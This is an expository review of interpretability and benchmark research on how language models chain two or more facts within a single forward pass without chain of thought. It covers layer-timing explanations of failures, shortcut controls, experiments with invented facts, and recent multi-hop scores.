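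Even these models probably didn't use a fixed number of layers for each hop. The smallest had 12 layers and still learned stories with up to ten hops. Combining ten relations in pairs would take only four rounds. Patching showed that the fine-tuned models passed information about early relations to the positions of later ones before they reached the question, so they could have worked on several parts of the chain in parallel.

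### Later turns of an agent's work

Cui and Luo (2026), in *Do Agents Think Deeper?*, report that agents use more of their layers as a task goes on. An agent is a model that works on a task over several turns, using tools. They used Minimax-M2 to generate records of complete tasks in research, programming and table processing, then measured how skipping layers affected models' predictions as they processed these records turn by turn. In a programming example with the 48-layer Qwen3-30B-Thinking, the middle and deep layers had little effect on future predictions in the first turn. By the fourth turn, layers 10 to 45 had a much larger effect, and more layers depended strongly on earlier ones.

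Cui and Luo found the same change in two sets of tasks, and in both Minimax-M2 and Qwen3. They attribute it to the growing complexity of the task, but the input also gets longer with every turn, and neither of their checks separates complexity from length. Length alone could raise their measure of dependence between layers, because it takes the largest effect at any position. If each position had a 1 in 1,000 chance of showing a strong dependence, a text of 1,000 tokens would have a 63% chance of containing at least one, and a text of 10,000 tokens would be almost certain to.

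Cui and Luo report effective depth by type of task, not by turn, and these results give less support to the idea that agents think deeper. For the two Qwen3 models, the ratio was 0.40 to 0.42 by cosine similarity in all three domains, and 0.92 to 0.98 by the logit lens measures. GLM-4.5-Air's cosine ratio varied much more, from 0.28 for research to 0.74 for programming and tables. Cui and Luo suggest that this model routes different tasks through different specialised sublayers, but they didn't test this.

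A later turn also doesn't necessarily require a longer chain of reasoning. In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026) examined 734 tasks in which agents type commands into a terminal. They told agents the turn limit and looked for the smallest limit under which each task could be solved. Of the automatically generated tasks that a model could solve, 94% needed three turns or fewer. Without a limit, the number of turns agents took largely reflected their habits. The tasks' difficulty labels barely predicted how often models passed.

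Even when a turn depends on earlier ones, their results are already in the text, so the model can use them from its first layer. Researchers could test whether complexity itself makes the model use more layers by padding a first turn with irrelevant text until it is as long as a fourth turn, or by keeping the length fixed and varying how many unwritten steps the next token requires.

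## How does a model chain two facts in one forward pass, and why does it sometimes fail?

The invented 80-layer model retrieves Lennon's name at "Imagine", moves it to the end of the sentence and uses it there to retrieve Yoko Ono's name. Biran and colleagues found much the same order of events in six real models. Models often fail to combine two facts that they can recall separately, and Biran and colleagues proposed that the first retrieval may finish too late for the remaining layers to perform the second. Later experiments confirm that timing matters, but they support different explanations of why a late result can't be used, and some failures seem to have other causes.

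### Following the Imagine question through the layers

Biran and colleagues built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each question combines a fact that leads to a well-documented entity, called the bridge, with a second fact about that entity. They tested LLaMA 2 (7 and 13 billion parameters), LLaMA 3 (8 and 70 billion) and Pythia (6.9 and 12 billion), which have between 32 and 80 layers. For each model, they filtered out questions it might answer through memorised shortcuts, which left between 70,334 and 74,056 questions.

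From these, the researchers sampled two groups of questions per model. In one group, the model answered both the full question and the first hop correctly. In the other, it answered each hop correctly on its own but got the full question wrong, so a missing fact can't explain the failure. The groups had 172 to 656 questions each.

Biran and colleagues then examined two positions in each question. At the last token of "Imagine", the model has just processed the whole description of Lennon. At the last token of the prompt, "is", it must predict the answer. They used Patchscopes to insert the state recorded at each layer into another prompt and check whether the model then output the bridge or the answer. The table shows the average layer at which each name first became readable in correctly answered questions. Brackets show the share of questions in which the name became readable at all.

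| Model | Layers | Bridge at "Imagine" | Bridge at "is" | Answer at "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 (56%) | 15.3 (41%) | 16.2 (73%) |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 (49%) | 18.2 (34%) | 16.9 (71%) |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 (46%) | 14.3 (37%) | 13.5 (74%) |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 (63%) | 35.2 (46%) | 30.7 (86%) |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 (75%) | 11.4 (75%) | 14.1 (80%) |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 (73%) | 12.2 (66%) | 13.5 (77%) |

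In every model, the bridge became readable at "Imagine" before the answer became readable at "is", by an average of 4 to 9 layers. The gap was smallest in LLaMA 3 70B, which has the most layers. The averages for the bridge and the answer cover different sets of questions, so the gap doesn't measure how long a hop takes.

If the model looks up Lennon's spouse at "is", his name should become readable there before hers. In three of the six models, his name became readable later on average. This may only reflect the limits of Patchscopes, which found the bridge at "is" in fewer than half of the questions for those three models. But a model could also begin the second hop at "Imagine", because "spouse" comes earlier in the sentence and attention can bring it there. Liu and colleagues, in their work on layer-order inversion, could sometimes read the final answer of a two-hop question from the last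 token of its subject. In Llama 3 8B, the answer became readable there at layer 5.2 on average, shortly after the bridge at layer 4.6. Readings from such early layers are noisy, but some of the information that moves to "is" may already be about Yoko Ono.

Biran and colleagues tested whether information moves between the two positions by stopping "is" from attending to "Imagine" in seven neighbouring layers at a time and checking whether the model still answered correctly. They also looked for the bridge at "is" with Patchscopes and in the vectors that the attention and MLP sublayers add there. At least one of these methods detected a transfer in 78% to 97% of the correctly answered questions. The average layer where the transfer first appeared ranged from 10 to 29 across models. Only the blocking test shows that the answer depends on the transfer, but the researchers don't report its results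 separately.

Once the answer is readable, the model still has to make it more probable than other words. In LLaMA 3 70B, Patchscopes could read the answer at layer 31 on average. In about half of the questions, an MLP sublayer added a vector that favoured the predicted word over all others, but this first happened at about layer 68. Attention sublayers did the same in 22% of questions. The long gap is consistent with the finding of Csordás and colleagues that layers in the second half of a similar model mostly adjust the current prediction.

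### Replacing Texas with California

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) changed the bridge to test whether a model uses it to find the answer. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. The model completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the bridge was Texas.

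Lindsey and colleagues first drew an attribution graph, using a replacement model with 30 million features, and sorted the active features by hand into groups with related meanings. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to activate features that make the model say "Austin". A separate branch leads from "capital" to features that favour the names of capitals in general. This branch doesn't depend on the Texas features, so it can run in parallel with the Dallas-to-Texas step until both branches meet at "Austin". The graph also contains a direct path from Dallas to "Austin". They call this "shortcut" reasoning and conclude that it operates alongside the two-step path.

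Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers checked it in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. They suppressed one group of features at a time by setting its activity to a negative value:

- When they suppressed Dallas, the Texas features weakened, but the features for capitals in general hardly changed. The model named the capitals of other states.
- When they suppressed "capital", the features for capitals in general weakened, but Texas hardly changed.
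- When they suppressed the features for capitals in general, the model gave completions that weren't capitals.

The researchers then replaced Dallas with Oakland in the sentence and recorded the features for California. Back in the Dallas sentence, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". The second hop therefore used the result of the first. The swap also tests the direct path from Dallas to Austin, which should still have been active because the prompt still mentioned Dallas. That path was too weak to keep the answer at "Austin", at least at the intervention strength they chose.

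Some replacements that weren't US states needed a stronger intervention. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these replacements fit less naturally into the mechanism the sentence had set up.

The example shows that a production model can take two dependent steps, but not how often it does. Lindsey and colleagues obtained satisfying graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe the published cases as a biased sample. Their graphs also take the model's attention patterns as given, so they don't explain why the last token attends to "Dallas". Biran and colleagues' blocking experiments address that part of the process more directly.

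### Correct answers without a visible bridge

Other questions seem to involve no such intermediate step. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) gave models 18 two-step tasks, such as translating the opposite of a word into Spanish or giving the birth year of a film's director. Each prompt included ten solved examples. They then used the logit lens to look for the intermediate result in Llama 3 3B, a small model, on the 12 tasks where it answered enough questions correctly.

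In the translation task, the English antonym appeared before the model produced the Spanish word. In the film task, the director's name never became visible, although the model answered correctly. Across individual questions, 82% showed either a strong trace of the intermediate result or almost none. The researchers repeated the analysis with a version of Patchscopes and got similar results, so the pattern doesn't depend on the logit lens alone.

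Khandelwal and Pavlick tried to predict the output vector of the answer by adding a fixed vector to the embedding of the input, using the same fixed vector for every question in a task. The better this worked, the weaker the trace of an intermediate result. Across tasks in Llama 3 3B, the fit of this addition accounted for 65% of the variation in the strength of the trace. The model may therefore treat some pairs of hops as a single relation that it applies in one step.

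### Why a late bridge could cause a failure

Models often fail two-hop questions even when they can answer both parts separately. Liu and colleagues found 1,029 two-hop questions in MQuAKE for which Llama 3 8B answered both single-fact questions correctly, but it got 420 of the two-hop questions wrong.

Biran and colleagues trace such failures to where a model stores its facts. Each layer has its own weights, so one layer may retrieve a fact that the next cannot. In the Imagine question, Lennon's name appears only after several layers have run. If the fact about his spouse is stored in those layers, the model can't retrieve it from there and needs a second copy in a later layer. A model that runs through the same layers repeatedly can avoid this problem. In *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026), such a model used the same stored copy of a fact for direct questions and for the second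 hop.

If the model fails because the bridge appears too late, the bridge should become readable at a later layer in failed questions than in correct ones. The table gives, for each group, the average layer at which Patchscopes first found the bridge at "Imagine" and the average layer at which any method first detected a transfer to "is".

| Model | Bridge readable, correct | Bridge readable, failed | Transfer detected, correct | Transfer detected, failed |
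|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 8.9 | 9.1 | 12.8 | 8.1 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 7.7 | 7.4 | 15.5 | 17.0 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 8.9 | 11.9 | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 27.1 | 29.2 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 5.4 | 4.9 | 11.9 | 8.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 5.0 | 6.3 | 11.2 | 9.3 |

The bridge appeared later in failed questions than in correctly answered ones in four of the six models, though the difference in LLaMA 2 7B was only 0.2 layers. In LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, it appeared slightly earlier in failed questions. The bridge appearing too late therefore can't be the usual cause of failure in those two models, unless Patchscopes misses the questions where the delay causes the failure.

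The transfer to "is" differed more. In every model except LLaMA 2 13B, it came earlier in failed questions than in correct ones. In LLaMA 2 7B and both LLaMA 3 models, it even came before the bridge was readable at "Imagine", so information about the song may have reached the last token before the model had identified the performer. However, the blocking test was less strict for failed questions, where any change in the generated text counted, than for correct questions, where blocking attention had to make the answer wrong. This difference in criteria makes early detections more likely for failed questions and could explain part of the gap.

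### Back-patching

Biran and colleagues then asked whether a failed question could succeed if the model had another chance to use its early layers. Their method, back-patching, works as follows:

1. Run the question normally and record the state at one position after a later layer, such as layer 15.
2. Run the same question again. At an earlier layer, such as layer 6, replace the state at the same position with the recorded one.
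3. Let the remaining layers run as usual and read the model's answer.
4. Repeat this with other pairs of layers, and count the question as repaired if any pair produces the correct answer.

Suppose Lennon's name forms at "Imagine" by layer 15, but most of the information that moves from there to "is" does so between layers 8 and 12. After the patch, the name is present from layer 6, in time for the transfer. Researchers don't need to know the bridge or supply new information, because the recorded state comes from the model's own run on the same question.

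Back-patching at "Imagine" repaired 32% to 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model. The highest figure was for Pythia 6.9B, one of the two models in which the bridge had not appeared late. Back-patching at "is" repaired 36% to 62%. The LLaMA models benefited more from patches at "is", so they may fail more often in the stages at the last position.

These percentages show that a repair exists for many questions, but not that anyone could find it without knowing the answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs of a later and an earlier layer, and a model with 80 has 3,160. If each of 496 pairs had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of producing the right answer, 39% of the questions would count as repaired. Neighbouring pairs have similar effects, so the rate of lucky repairs would be lower. But lucky repairs could also be more likely than this assumes, because the models store both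 facts and the correct answer may have been a close second in some failed questions, where almost any disturbance could move it into first place.

As a control, Biran and colleagues applied back-patching to questions that the models had answered correctly, and all of them still had a correct answer. This is a weak test, because a question passes if even one of hundreds of layer pairs leaves its answer correct. It doesn't measure how many correct answers a fixed pair of layers would make wrong. The researchers also didn't compare their patches with random vectors or with states from unrelated questions, which would show how many of the corrected answers are due to chance.

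The layers at which patches succeeded offer better support. In LLaMA 2 13B, successful patches at "Imagine" mostly used states from the lower layers, where the model resolves the first hop. Those at "is" mostly moved states from upper layers, where it resolves the second hop, into lower ones. Patches into the upper layers at "Imagine" never worked, presumably because too few layers remained to complete the question. But random disturbances might also have more effect in early layers, so this last result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

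Even when the patch really fixes a failure, it may do so by giving the first hop more layers to finish, making the bridge available before the "is" position attends to it, or returning the bridge to layers that store the second fact. Biran and colleagues don't present the method as a practical remedy, and they expect chain of thought to work far better when the only goal is a correct answer.

### What makes a late bridge useless?

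Later studies have tried to separate these causes. In *Racing Thoughts*, Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024) propose that a model can fail when one part of a prompt reads from another part too early. They gave Gemma 2 9B prompts that mention a fishing rod and then a bank, and asked whether the bank is a geographical feature. To answer, the model must work out the meaning of "bank" before the question's tokens read from it. Unrelated sentences in the prompt delayed that interpretation and lowered accuracy.

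Lepori and colleagues then blocked attention to parts of the prompt in five layers at a time. Blocking the sentence about the fishing rod reduced accuracy, and blocking the unrelated sentences improved it, but only in about the first half of the layers. After that, the answer was already determined, and a better representation of "bank" would have come too late. These prompts state the decisive information, so no layer needs to hold a stored second fact. A result can therefore go unused simply because later positions have already read from the position where it appears.

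*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) measured how late a bridge can arrive in questions about stored facts. The questions referred to an entity by a description, such as "the country of citizenship of" a given person. At the last token of the description, Shi replaced the state at one layer with the state from the same layer when the model reads the entity's name in a neutral sentence, such as "This is about Japan".

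Without the replacement, models answered 3% to 6% of these questions. With a replacement in the early to middle layers (2 to 10 in Qwen2.5-7B and 6 to 12 in Qwen3-8B), they answered 20% to 26%, compared with 22% to 34% when the question named the entity outright. Replacement in late layers failed. Shi concludes that there is a reading window, and that the second hop begins to read its bridge in the middle layers. Reading continues long after that, since cutting attention to the bridge in Qwen2.5-7B did little harm only from layer 24 of 28 onwards.

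Shi's result confirms that a bridge can come too late, but it fits less well with the explanation that the late layers lack facts about the bridge. The inserted state came from a run in which the model had processed "Japan" from the first layer onward, so it should already contain much of what the early layers retrieve about Japan. If the late layers only lacked those facts, inserting this state should have helped. More likely, later positions had already begun the second hop with the wrong information. This inference isn't certain, because a late state in a neutral sentence may mostly encode information about the next word and contain little about the country.

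Shi also fine-tuned models on changed facts, such as a new citizenship, and tested them on 213 questions that needed the new fact as a bridge. Qwen2.5-7B answered 21–28% of them correctly, depending on the fine-tuning method. When Shi inserted the representation of the new entity at one layer inside the reading window, accuracy rose to 54–55%. As a control, which the back-patching experiments lacked, Shi inserted the old entity or an unrelated one, and accuracy was at most 20% in any of the three models tested. The improvement therefore depended on the particular entity, and the later layers could often complete the second hop once they received it.

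With the same replacement, Qwen2.5-7B answered 68% of the questions correctly before fine-tuning, compared with 51% of the corresponding questions about its original facts. This suggests that a poor or late representation of the bridge also accounts for some ordinary failures, but it doesn't account for all of them. The models tested knew 86% to 91% of the second facts, so they still got a considerable share of questions wrong despite having the bridge in place and knowing the second fact.

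Models that process images provide further evidence that early layers hold facts which later layers can't retrieve. To answer a question about a person in a photograph, such a model must first recognise the person and then recall a fact about them. According to *Too Late to Recall* (2025), text models recall the fact using early MLP sublayers at the person's name. Three LLaVA models, which add image processing to existing text models, failed to use those sublayers when the person appeared in an image. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B used much the same route for names and images, so training can avoid the problem.

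Some failures may have causes other than timing. Liu and colleagues examined multi-hop questions that Llama 3 8B and GPT-J got wrong even though they had learned each fact. Facts from the later hops were less readable in the early layers, and even in the deep layers, the correct answer often didn't stand out from the bridge entities at the last token. They therefore distinguish weak recall from weak selection, where attention in the deep layers doesn't amplify the right candidate. They think back-patching works because it restores recall in the early layers. Their account relies less on strict hop-by-hop timing, although they too found that the bridge appeared before the answer in two-hop questions.

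Khandelwal and Pavlick also saw a weaker trace of the intermediate result when Llama 3 3B failed, but they found little evidence that the weak trace caused the failures. Across tasks, the strength of the trace accounted for only 22% of the variation in accuracy.

Their comparison of model sizes also casts doubt on the idea that models run out of layers. On four of the tasks, Llama 3 with one billion parameters failed 72% of the combined questions whose parts it could answer, while the version with 405 billion failed 39%. But the instruction-tuned 405-billion version did no better than the 70-billion one, although it has more layers. Extra layers would help little if training spread the same computation over all of them, as Csordás and colleagues suspect. Lennon's name would then form at a later layer, and the layers able to use it would also come later.

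## Is success at two-hop questions real composition or a shortcut?

A model can complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" correctly without retrieving Lennon. Texts about the song often mention Yoko Ono, who shares a writing credit on it, so a model may associate the song's title directly with her name. Experiments that control for such shortcuts show that models from 2023 and 2024 sometimes combined two facts in one forward pass, but less often than their scores on ordinary two-hop questions suggest.

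### Ways to reach the answer without the bridge

A model can answer some two-hop questions correctly without two retrievals. If the first and last entity of a question often appear together in training text, a model can learn to link them regardless of what the text says about them. A model can also guess. If a question asks for the country where a singer was born, "United States" will often be right, even if the model can't identify the singer. Some texts also state the combined fact outright, for example by calling Yoko Ono the wife of the man who recorded "Imagine", so a model can memorise it like any other fact.

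Biran and colleagues deleted part of each question to detect guesses that don't depend on the deleted part. This test is less reliable for detecting learned associations, because a model may need the whole question to recall a name it has often seen near "Imagine".

### Strengthening the bridge entity

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) looked for the two hops inside the model instead of scoring its answers. They tested LLaMA 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on 45,595 prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". In this example, the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder and the answer is Lula.

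For the first hop, they measured how strongly a model recalls the bridge at the last token of its description, here the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'". The recall score is the log probability that the logit lens gives to the first token of the bridge's name. They compared Wonder's score on this prompt with his score on a prompt that describes someone else, such as "the singer of 'Thriller'" or "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". The first hop counted as a success if his score was higher on the original prompt.

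For the second hop, they calculated the effect of a tiny change to the residual stream at that token, in the direction that raises the recall score fastest. They checked whether this change would make the model's output more like its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". If $p_2$ and $p_1$ are the output distributions for the two-hop and one-hop prompts, and $H$ is the cross-entropy between them, the consistency score is

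$$C=-\tfrac{1}{2}H(p_2,p_1)-\tfrac{1}{2}H(p_1,p_2)$$

The second hop counted as a success if $C$ increased. A model that has memorised a link from "Superstition" to "Lula" can answer correctly without using Wonder, so this test is better evidence of whether the model uses the bridge than a correct answer is. The table shows the share of successes at the best layer. Chance is 50% in every column.

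| LLaMA 2 | First hop, song changed | First hop, relation changed | Second hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 71% | 63% | 64% |
| 13B | 72% | 64% | 65% |
| 70B | 78% | 76% | 61% |

Yang and colleagues call the evidence substantial for the first hop and moderate for the second. Only the first hop improved with model size. They suggest that this could explain why an earlier study found that the "compositionality gap" didn't shrink as models grew. This gap is the share of questions that a model gets wrong although it can answer both parts.

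Both tests succeeded for about 40% of prompts, compared with the 25% expected if each were a coin toss. This adds little to the separate results, because the two hops succeeded together about as often as two unrelated outcomes would. In the 7B model, the combined success rate peaked at 46% when the researchers changed the song, and multiplying the separate rates of 71% and 64% gives 45%.

The test also records only the direction of an effect, so a tiny increase in consistency counts as much as a large one. Pushing the stream towards "Stevie" might make names associated with him more likely without the model looking up his mother. On the other hand, the researchers changed one layer at a time, so they may have missed hops that the model spreads over several layers.

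Results also vary widely by question type, which the averages don't show. For 12 of the 52 types, the 70B model passed both tests in more than 64% of prompts, the rate two hops would reach together if each succeeded 80% of the time. For questions asking for the president of the country with a given national anthem, the second hop succeeded in 82% to 89% of prompts, depending on the model.

### Questions whose two ends never meet

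Nine months later, the same five researchers scored models' answers instead, but tried to remove every question that a shortcut could answer (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024, *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*). One question they exclude is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge is 1984 and the answer is the United States, but Johansson was also born there, so a model might give that answer just by connecting her with the country.

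The researchers started with about 100,000 questions. They kept a question only if none of 4.8 billion documents mentioned both its first entity and its answer, under any of their recorded names. These documents stood in for the models' training data, which most developers don't publish. The researchers also dropped questions whose first entity makes the bridge entity easy to guess, as "University of Washington" does for the United States. They then removed some questions of the most common type, which left 7,232 in the final dataset, SOCRATES.

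For each model, they then set aside questions that it could still answer with the first entity deleted, and those where it wrote down the bridge before the answer. Of the remaining questions whose two facts the model knew, they calculated the share it answered correctly without CoT, which they call latent composability. They tested 41 models, and these two did best:

| Questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
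|---|---|---|
| All | 8.4% | 7.6% |
| Bridge is a country | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Bridge is a year | 6.7% | 5.7% |

The overall figures are low largely because of the mix of questions. The bridge is a year in 6,975 of the 7,232 questions and a country in only 166, because the co-occurrence filter removed most of the country questions. Yang and colleagues point out that the same models would have looked strong on a dataset made mostly of country questions. A single average for two-hop reasoning therefore means very little without a breakdown by type of fact.

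With CoT, GPT-4o correctly answered 92.8% of the questions whose facts it knew, and its accuracy varied much less between types. Telling a model to think step by step "only internally" didn't help. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 6.1% with that instruction. Without CoT, larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones from the same family. GPT-4o was 6.7 percentage points ahead of GPT-4o mini on the questions both could be tested on, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was 2.4 points ahead of Gemini 1.5 Flash.

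To see how much the controls mattered, the researchers built a second dataset with nearly the same mix of question types but without the filters. Average latent composability was about three times as high on this dataset. Part of that difference comes from counting guesses and answers where the model had written down the bridge entity, so associations between names don't account for all of it.

They also examined Compositional Celebrities, an older dataset of two-hop questions about famous people. In 85% of its questions, the person and the answer appeared together in at least one document of a large public training corpus. The share that models answer by association may be lower, since a model may learn nothing from one document among billions. The filter is deliberately strict in removing all such questions, and it probably keeps more of those about obscure people and institutions, because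 famous ones are mentioned alongside so many other things.

### Is the country result a leftover shortcut?

A score above 80% on country questions could still come from associations that the filter missed. Yang and colleagues checked this by searching Google for pages that mention both the first entity and the answer. When they removed the questions with such pages, latent composability fell by an average of only 3% of its original value. The check covered only the five models that had at least 30 usable questions left.

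They also used Patchscopes on Mistral 7B, a small open model, and could read the bridge from its states more often for country questions than for year questions. This fits the idea that the model finds the country first, although a readable bridge doesn't prove that later layers use it.

It is unclear why countries work so much better as bridges than years. The researchers speculate that training text more often presents facts about countries together or already combined. The number of possible bridges probably isn't the reason, because there are about as many countries as possible birth years for people who are alive or recently died.

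OLMo 7B allowed a more direct test because its developers publish its training text in order. The researchers searched the actual training sequences, rather than a proxy collection, to find questions whose first entity and answer never appeared in the same sequence. They found 110 such questions where the model knew both facts at some point in training and didn't seem to guess. It answered 13 of them correctly at some point, and in 12 of those cases it had learned both facts before it first got the combined question right.

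Composition would produce this order. However, the researchers tested 557 saved versions of the model and counted a success in any of them, so the model had many chances to answer correctly by luck. They also say there are too few cases for quantitative analysis.

### Russ, Hay and the city of Showing

Researchers can rule out memorised answers more firmly by inventing the facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024, revised 2025), Balesni, Korbak and Evans made up 693 married couples and gave one partner in each a birthplace. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in Showing. The two-hop question is where Russ's spouse was born.

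They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on these facts, each in 30 different wordings. For 450 of the couples, the training data also contained the two-hop question, answered both with and without CoT, so that the models could learn to combine such facts. For the other 243, it contained only the single facts, in separate documents.

On those 243 couples, the models recalled the single facts almost perfectly and did well on two-hop questions with CoT. Without CoT, all four performed at chance level. In the two open models, where loss could also be measured, the loss on the correct answer was about the same as on answers shuffled between questions. These models therefore gave the correct city about as much probability as another couple's city.

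One possible cause is that the model stores the marriage in a later layer than the birthplace, the problem of layer positions discussed above. If training placed facts in random layers, the marriage should still come first about half the time, so accuracy should be about 50% if this were the only cause. Balesni and colleagues tested this explanation anyway by training Llama 3 8B in stages. They updated only layers 0 to 12 on the marriages and only layers 12 to 24 on the birthplaces, then updated all layers on the two-hop questions, and repeated the sequence.

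The model still failed, as its loss fell slightly but stayed near chance. The staged training also made it worse at single facts and at chain-of-thought reasoning, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of storage order. Changing only the early layers also doesn't guarantee that "Hay" is ready for use by layer 12, because the unchanged layers above may help turn the stored fact into an answer.

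In another attempt, the researchers rewarded the model for representing the bridge at layer 10, at the end of the description "Russ's spouse". One version of the reward used the logit lens, and the other compared the state with the embedding of the spouse's name. The model learned to represent the bridge there for the questions it trained on but not for new ones. Because the bridge was never well represented on new questions, the experiment doesn't show whether that would have been enough for the second hop.

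### When both facts share a document or a prompt

Llama 3 8B could answer some new two-hop questions without CoT once the researchers put both facts about a couple into one training document, with the marriage before the birthplace. Adding a sentence about the couple's heights and hobbies between the two facts made little difference. Facts about three other couples lowered accuracy but left it above chance, and facts about ten others reduced it to chance.

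This setting makes the shortcut possible again. Balesni and colleagues note that a model trained on a document that mentions Russ and later the city Showing learns to predict the city directly from his name. Even with three other couples in the document, a model that only remembered its four cities and picked one would be right a quarter of the time, far above chance for the whole set of cities. Accuracy above chance in this condition is therefore weak evidence of composition. It does show that a model's score can rise when related facts appear together in ordinary training text.

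Llama 3 8B also answered some questions without fine-tuning when the prompt contained the facts about the couple and ten others in random order. It had to combine the facts, because it had never seen them before. But it didn't have to recall them from its weights, and attention could reach both facts at once.

### One invented fact and one real one

In the last experiment, Balesni and colleagues invented only the first fact in each question. For example, they taught Llama 3 8B that the favourite programming language of a fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen is Scala. The model had already learned in pretraining that Martin Odersky created Scala. They then asked who created Nadia's favourite language. They built 17 datasets of this kind, with about 20 invented facts each, and trained a separate model on each.

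The models recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. Without CoT, they answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions. If answering requires the second, real fact, they could have answered at most about 65%, so they combined the facts in somewhat less than a third of the cases where they could have. Unlike the models that failed on Russ and Hay, these had no practice with two-hop questions. The researchers report that differences in learning rate, training time and rewording don't explain why these models did better.

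They consider this definitive evidence of latent two-hop reasoning, since no training text can have linked Nadia to Odersky. A few examples may still contain clues. In one, Nadia's country of birth is Finland, and her surname, Virtanen, is common there, so a model might associate her name with Finland's capital. But a surname can't help a model infer someone's favourite programming language.

The model might also be answering in one step instead of two. Each fictional person has only one fact, so fine-tuning might make the model's representation of Nadia resemble its representation of Scala, including information about Scala's creator. The model could then retrieve Odersky directly from Nadia's name at test time. Accuracy can't distinguish this from a two-step computation. Researchers could tell them apart by replacing Scala's representation with another language's while the model runs, as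 Lindsey and colleagues did with Texas and California.

### Why the origin of a fact matters

Balesni and colleagues suggest that the bridge entity has to serve as both an output and an input, and that its representations in these two roles may not match. When a model learns that Russ's spouse is Hay, it learns to produce "Hay" as an output, but to find Hay's birthplace it needs "Hay" as an input. CoT avoids the problem because the model writes the name, which then becomes part of its input. Shi similarly concludes that fine-tuning stores facts as answers to output, while the second hop takes them as input entities.

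A pretrained model has seen Scala in many texts, sometimes as the answer to a question and sometimes as the subject of one, so it may have a representation that works in both roles. It knows Hay as a person from only a handful of reworded sentences, and "hay" is also an ordinary word with unrelated associations. This difference would explain why the mixed questions work at all, though the researchers leave the cause open. They tested invented facts only in the first hop, so their experiments don't show whether a model can use one in the second.

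Experiments with small transformers point to the same conclusion. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* found that a model must in effect learn each fact twice to combine facts without CoT. Yao and colleagues found that the training data needed grows exponentially with the number of hops.

Transformers may therefore be able to take two dependent steps despite the failure with Russ and Hay, and they may score highly on questions about celebrities without taking both steps. Latent composition exists, but a model that can combine one pair of facts may fail on another pair it knows equally well, depending on how it learned them. So a model may fail a two-hop question because of the form in which it stored a fact, rather than because it has too few layers.

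These rates are out of date, because the newest models in the experiments came out in 2024 and later models do much better. On a newer set of questions from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions correctly without CoT, while GPT-4 answered 9.7%.

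## How many steps can the newest models take without writing them down?

Without chain of thought, the best model of late 2025 answered more than half of one set of two-hop questions and about a third of the three-hop ones. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, answers some questions with four or more hops. The evidence is limited to test scores because outside researchers can't intervene on these models' hidden states as they can on Llama's.

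### Chains of facts linked by numbers

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote the two-hop questions on which Gemini 3 Pro scored 60%, and published them in January 2026. Each question involves finding a whole number, such as an element's atomic number or a person's age at death, and then using it to look up something else. For example, one asks which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Other questions use the number to identify a US state by the order in which it joined the union, or the winner of an Oscar or a Nobel Prize in a given year. A third hop can then ask for the state's flower or the winner's year of birth.

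Yang and colleagues had searched billions of documents to exclude questions whose starting entity and answer appear together. Greenblatt relied on question design instead, since few texts are likely to connect Tesla with radon. He chose question types with so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would score below 5%, and applied the same rule to the intermediate results. He also avoided phrases such as "17th US president", which a model may recognise directly as another name for Andrew Johnson.

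Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single hops correctly and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing. Missing facts therefore explain few of its failures without written reasoning, though this check covers only one model.

Gemini 3 Pro answered 34% of the three-hop questions correctly. Claude Opus 4 answered 31% of the two-hop questions and 7% of the three-hop questions correctly, and did better than the newer Opus 4.5. Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions.

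The fall from two hops to three is about what independent errors would produce. A two-hop question has one point where the model must use a retrieved fact to retrieve another, and a three-hop question has two. If Gemini succeeds at each point 60% of the time, it should answer 36% of the three-hop questions, close to the actual 34%. It should also answer about 22% of the four-hop questions, but it answered fewer. A chain that long may not fit into the model's layers. However, the four-hop questions also combine different facts, and scores depend a good deal on which facts are used. On a set of better-known facts, Opus 4's two-hop score rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini's fell from 60% to 53%.

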